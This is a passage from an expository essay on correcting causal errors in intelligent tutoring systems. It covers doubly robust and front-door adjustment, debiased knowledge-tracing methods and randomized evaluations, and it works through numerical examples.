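The estimate is right on average if either the forecasts or the propensities are right. Suppose the platform's developers know the propensities but forecast a 78% chance of passing with hard sets for every student. Among the 800 strong students with hard sets, 96 more pass than forecast, and among the 200 struggling ones, 96 fewer do. Dividing these errors by the propensities, 0.80 and 0.20, gives +120 and −480. They sum to −360, or −18 percentage points across 2,000 students, so the estimate falls from 78% to 60%.

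Now suppose they correctly forecast 90% for strong students and 30% for struggling ones but use a propensity of 0.50 for everyone. The forecasts match the results in each group, so they need no correction, and their average is again 60%.

If the propensities and forecasts are both somewhat wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors. With propensities 10% too high and forecasts 10 points too low, the bias is only about 1 point. Using both protects developers from a badly built model, but it can't make up for a missing confounder. If the logs don't record which students are strong, both go badly wrong for the same reason. The forecast is 78% for everyone, every propensity is 0.50, the corrections of +192 and −192 cancel, and the estimate stays at 78%.

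### A way round a hidden confounder

Front-door adjustment can sometimes recover an effect even when a confounder is missing from the data. It requires that the action affect the outcome only through an intermediate step. Suppose teachers recommend a review to half their students, mostly those who look lost, and the recommendation works only by getting students to do extra practice. Of the students who get the recommendation, 80% do the practice, compared with 20% of the others.

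| Students | Pass rate with extra practice | Pass rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Review recommended | 60% | 40% |
| Not recommended | 90% | 70% |

In the raw logs, 56% of students pass after a recommendation and 74% without one, so recommending the review seems to do harm. But within each row, practice adds 20 points. A recommendation raises the share who practise by 60 percentage points, so its effect is 0.60 × 20, a gain of 12 points. In general,

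P(pass | do(a)) = sum over m of P(m | a) × [sum over a′ of P(pass | m, a′) × P(a′)]

where a is the action, m is the intermediate step, and a′ runs over all the possible actions.

*A Neural Mean Embedding Approach for Back-door and Front-door Adjustment* (2022) explains that every causal path from the action to the outcome must pass through the intermediate step. If a recommendation helps a student pass by encouraging them as well as by leading them to practise, the calculation misses the effect of the encouragement. There must also be no hidden factor that influences both the recommendation and practice or, among students with the same recommendation, both practice and passing. Most schools would fail this last condition because conscientious students practise more and are more likely to pass anyway.

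*Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder* (2023) calls the standard requirement too strict for many practical uses and proposes a version that allows some confounders if researchers have recorded them. This version might help if a school had a good record of students' conscientiousness.

### Repairing the student model

Researchers have applied similar ideas to knowledge tracing. *Temporal Smoothness Doubly Robust Learning for Debiased Knowledge Tracing* reviews several of these methods before presenting its own.

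The CORE method deals with answer bias. If 90% of students get a question right, a student model can predict most answers to it without tracking what anyone knows. CORE estimates how much of the prediction comes directly from the question and subtracts it, leaving the part that should depend on the student's knowledge. This assumes that the two parts can be separated. That is difficult in an adaptive tutor, which gives hard questions to strong students, so a question's success rate partly reflects which students were given it. Subtracting the question's effect may therefore also remove some information about knowledge.

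DisKT makes a similar subtraction to deal with students' uneven performance across skills. In a comparison of six student models on nine sets of logs, it had the highest AUC on four. SparseKT, which uses only the most relevant past answers and no causal model, had the highest on the other five.

Huang and colleagues (2024) built front-door adjustment into a neural network to isolate the path from knowledge to performance when some confounders are missing. Their method works only if the network's internal summary of a student meets the front-door conditions, which researchers can't confirm from logs alone.

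The doubly robust method of 2026 deals with the bias caused when students skip problems. One network estimates the probability that a student with a given history attempts each skill. A second estimates how large the student model's error would be on skills she didn't attempt. The method combines the two estimates using the doubly robust formula, with forecasting errors in place of exam results. It also penalises sudden jumps in the second network's summary of the student. The method assumes that a student's recorded history explains what she skips. That assumption fails if she skips a problem because she is tired, unless the tiredness shows in her earlier answers.

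Adding this method to the six student models raised the AUC in 52 of 54 comparisons. The largest gain was from 0.735 to 0.772, on a small set of logs from a probability and statistics course. The gains were about 1% or less on EdNet, a set of logs from a platform that makes students finish bundles of questions. The researchers see this as a sign that the method helps most where students are freer to skip.

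The researchers also simulated logs in which students skipped very easy and very hard problems to varying degrees. Averaged over the six models, the method raised the AUC by 0.013 when skipping was strongest and by 0.014 when nobody skipped. They suggest that the method may still help without skipping because it prevents overfitting. If so, this could also explain much of the gain on real logs.

A test of the separate components supports this suspicion. On the probability and statistics logs, the doubly robust correction alone raised the AUC by an average of 0.003, while the complete method raised it by 0.023. Most of the improvement came from training the networks together and smoothing the second one's summaries. These techniques may be useful, but the improvement they produced isn't evidence that the method removed selection bias.

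### Higher accuracy and causal errors

Developers can't tell from a rise in accuracy on old logs whether they have removed a causal error, and a successful correction can even lower that accuracy. In the constructed school, the uncorrected estimates give students with hard sets a 78% chance of passing and the others 56%. Students with hard sets did pass more often while the teachers assigned the sets, so these estimates have an AUC of 0.62 on the teachers' logs. The correct causal estimates are 60% for hard sets and 65% for the others, which reverses the ranking and gives an AUC of 0.38 on the same logs, worse than guessing.

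On students whose sets depended on a coin toss, the correct estimates score 0.53 and the uncorrected ones 0.47. Randomly assigning a share of students is therefore useful for testing a new model as well as training it. Even with random assignment, a tutor can't use a student model that only forecasts answers to choose between actions until the model also predicts what would happen after each one.

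The best test of a repaired student model is to put it in a tutor and compare students' results. Lyu, Borchers and colleagues (2026) did this with MathTutor, a program for US middle schools, in *Evaluating a Data-Driven Redesign Process for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. Using logs from 103 earlier students, they found skills that the old model had merged, such as reading a point that lies between two labelled grid lines. They split these skills, added practice on them and changed how the tutor chose problems. Then 123 students used both versions for three days each, in random order.

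| | Original tutor | Redesigned tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in share of test correct | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Estimated total of skills mastered | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Average estimated mastery per skill | 0.66 | 0.68 |

A developer with only the logs could have reported a 26% rise in mastery. Lyu and colleagues explain that the total rose because the redesigned tutor covered five more skills, and that the small difference in mastery per skill could be due to chance. The redesign may still be useful, since the test had no questions on reading between grid lines and students had only six short practice sessions. In an earlier month-long study of the same approach, students learned more with a redesigned tutor.

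### Invariant training

Another approach automates the last section's comparison between schools. Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a model on data from several settings and favours features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. Like a comparison by hand, it keeps a false gap that is the same in every school and may discard a real effect that varies with the mix of students. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as methods of this kind on image data.

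### Limiting the harm

Some causal errors will survive all of this, so a tutor's design should limit how much damage they do.

One safeguard is to make placements expire. If a tutor moves a student to easier work, it can test her two weeks later on problems from the level she left and move her back if she does well. A mistaken placement then lasts weeks instead of a year. The test also gives the developers some evidence about students they would otherwise see only on easy work, much like the periodic probes in the simulations of biased grading. A placement that the school can't easily reverse, such as a lower mathematics course, should not depend on the tutor's estimate alone.

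Teachers should also be able to override the tutor and briefly record why. A teacher who replaces a hard problem set because a student looks confused helps that student immediately, and the note records a confounder that would otherwise be missing from the logs. If the same reason keeps appearing, the developers can add it to the student model or use it to adjust their estimates.

Overrides complicate random assignment because teachers make them for particular students. Developers should therefore compare students by the set they were randomly assigned, even if they did the other one. If teachers switch a tenth of the students in each group to the other set, and the effect would have been the same for those students as for the rest, the 5-point difference shrinks to 4 and the trial needs about 56% more students to detect it as reliably. It is reasonable to enlarge the trial so that teachers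 can prevent obvious mistakes.

Finally, the tutor's objective should include what students can do later without help. ALEKS already collects this kind of measure. Its regular progress assessments include one extra problem on a randomly chosen topic, and the answer doesn't affect the student's result. If she mastered the topic earlier, her answer shows whether she still remembers it, sometimes more than two months later.

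Developers would like a quicker substitute for a delayed test, but a good one is hard to find. Prihar reports an attempt to use many features of students' behaviour to predict their scores on tests taken after ASSISTments assignments. None of the features or models predicted scores better than whether the student got the next problem right. A tutor could use that quick measure to drop explanations that clearly confuse students, and make a change permanent only after students in the random share have taken a delayed test.
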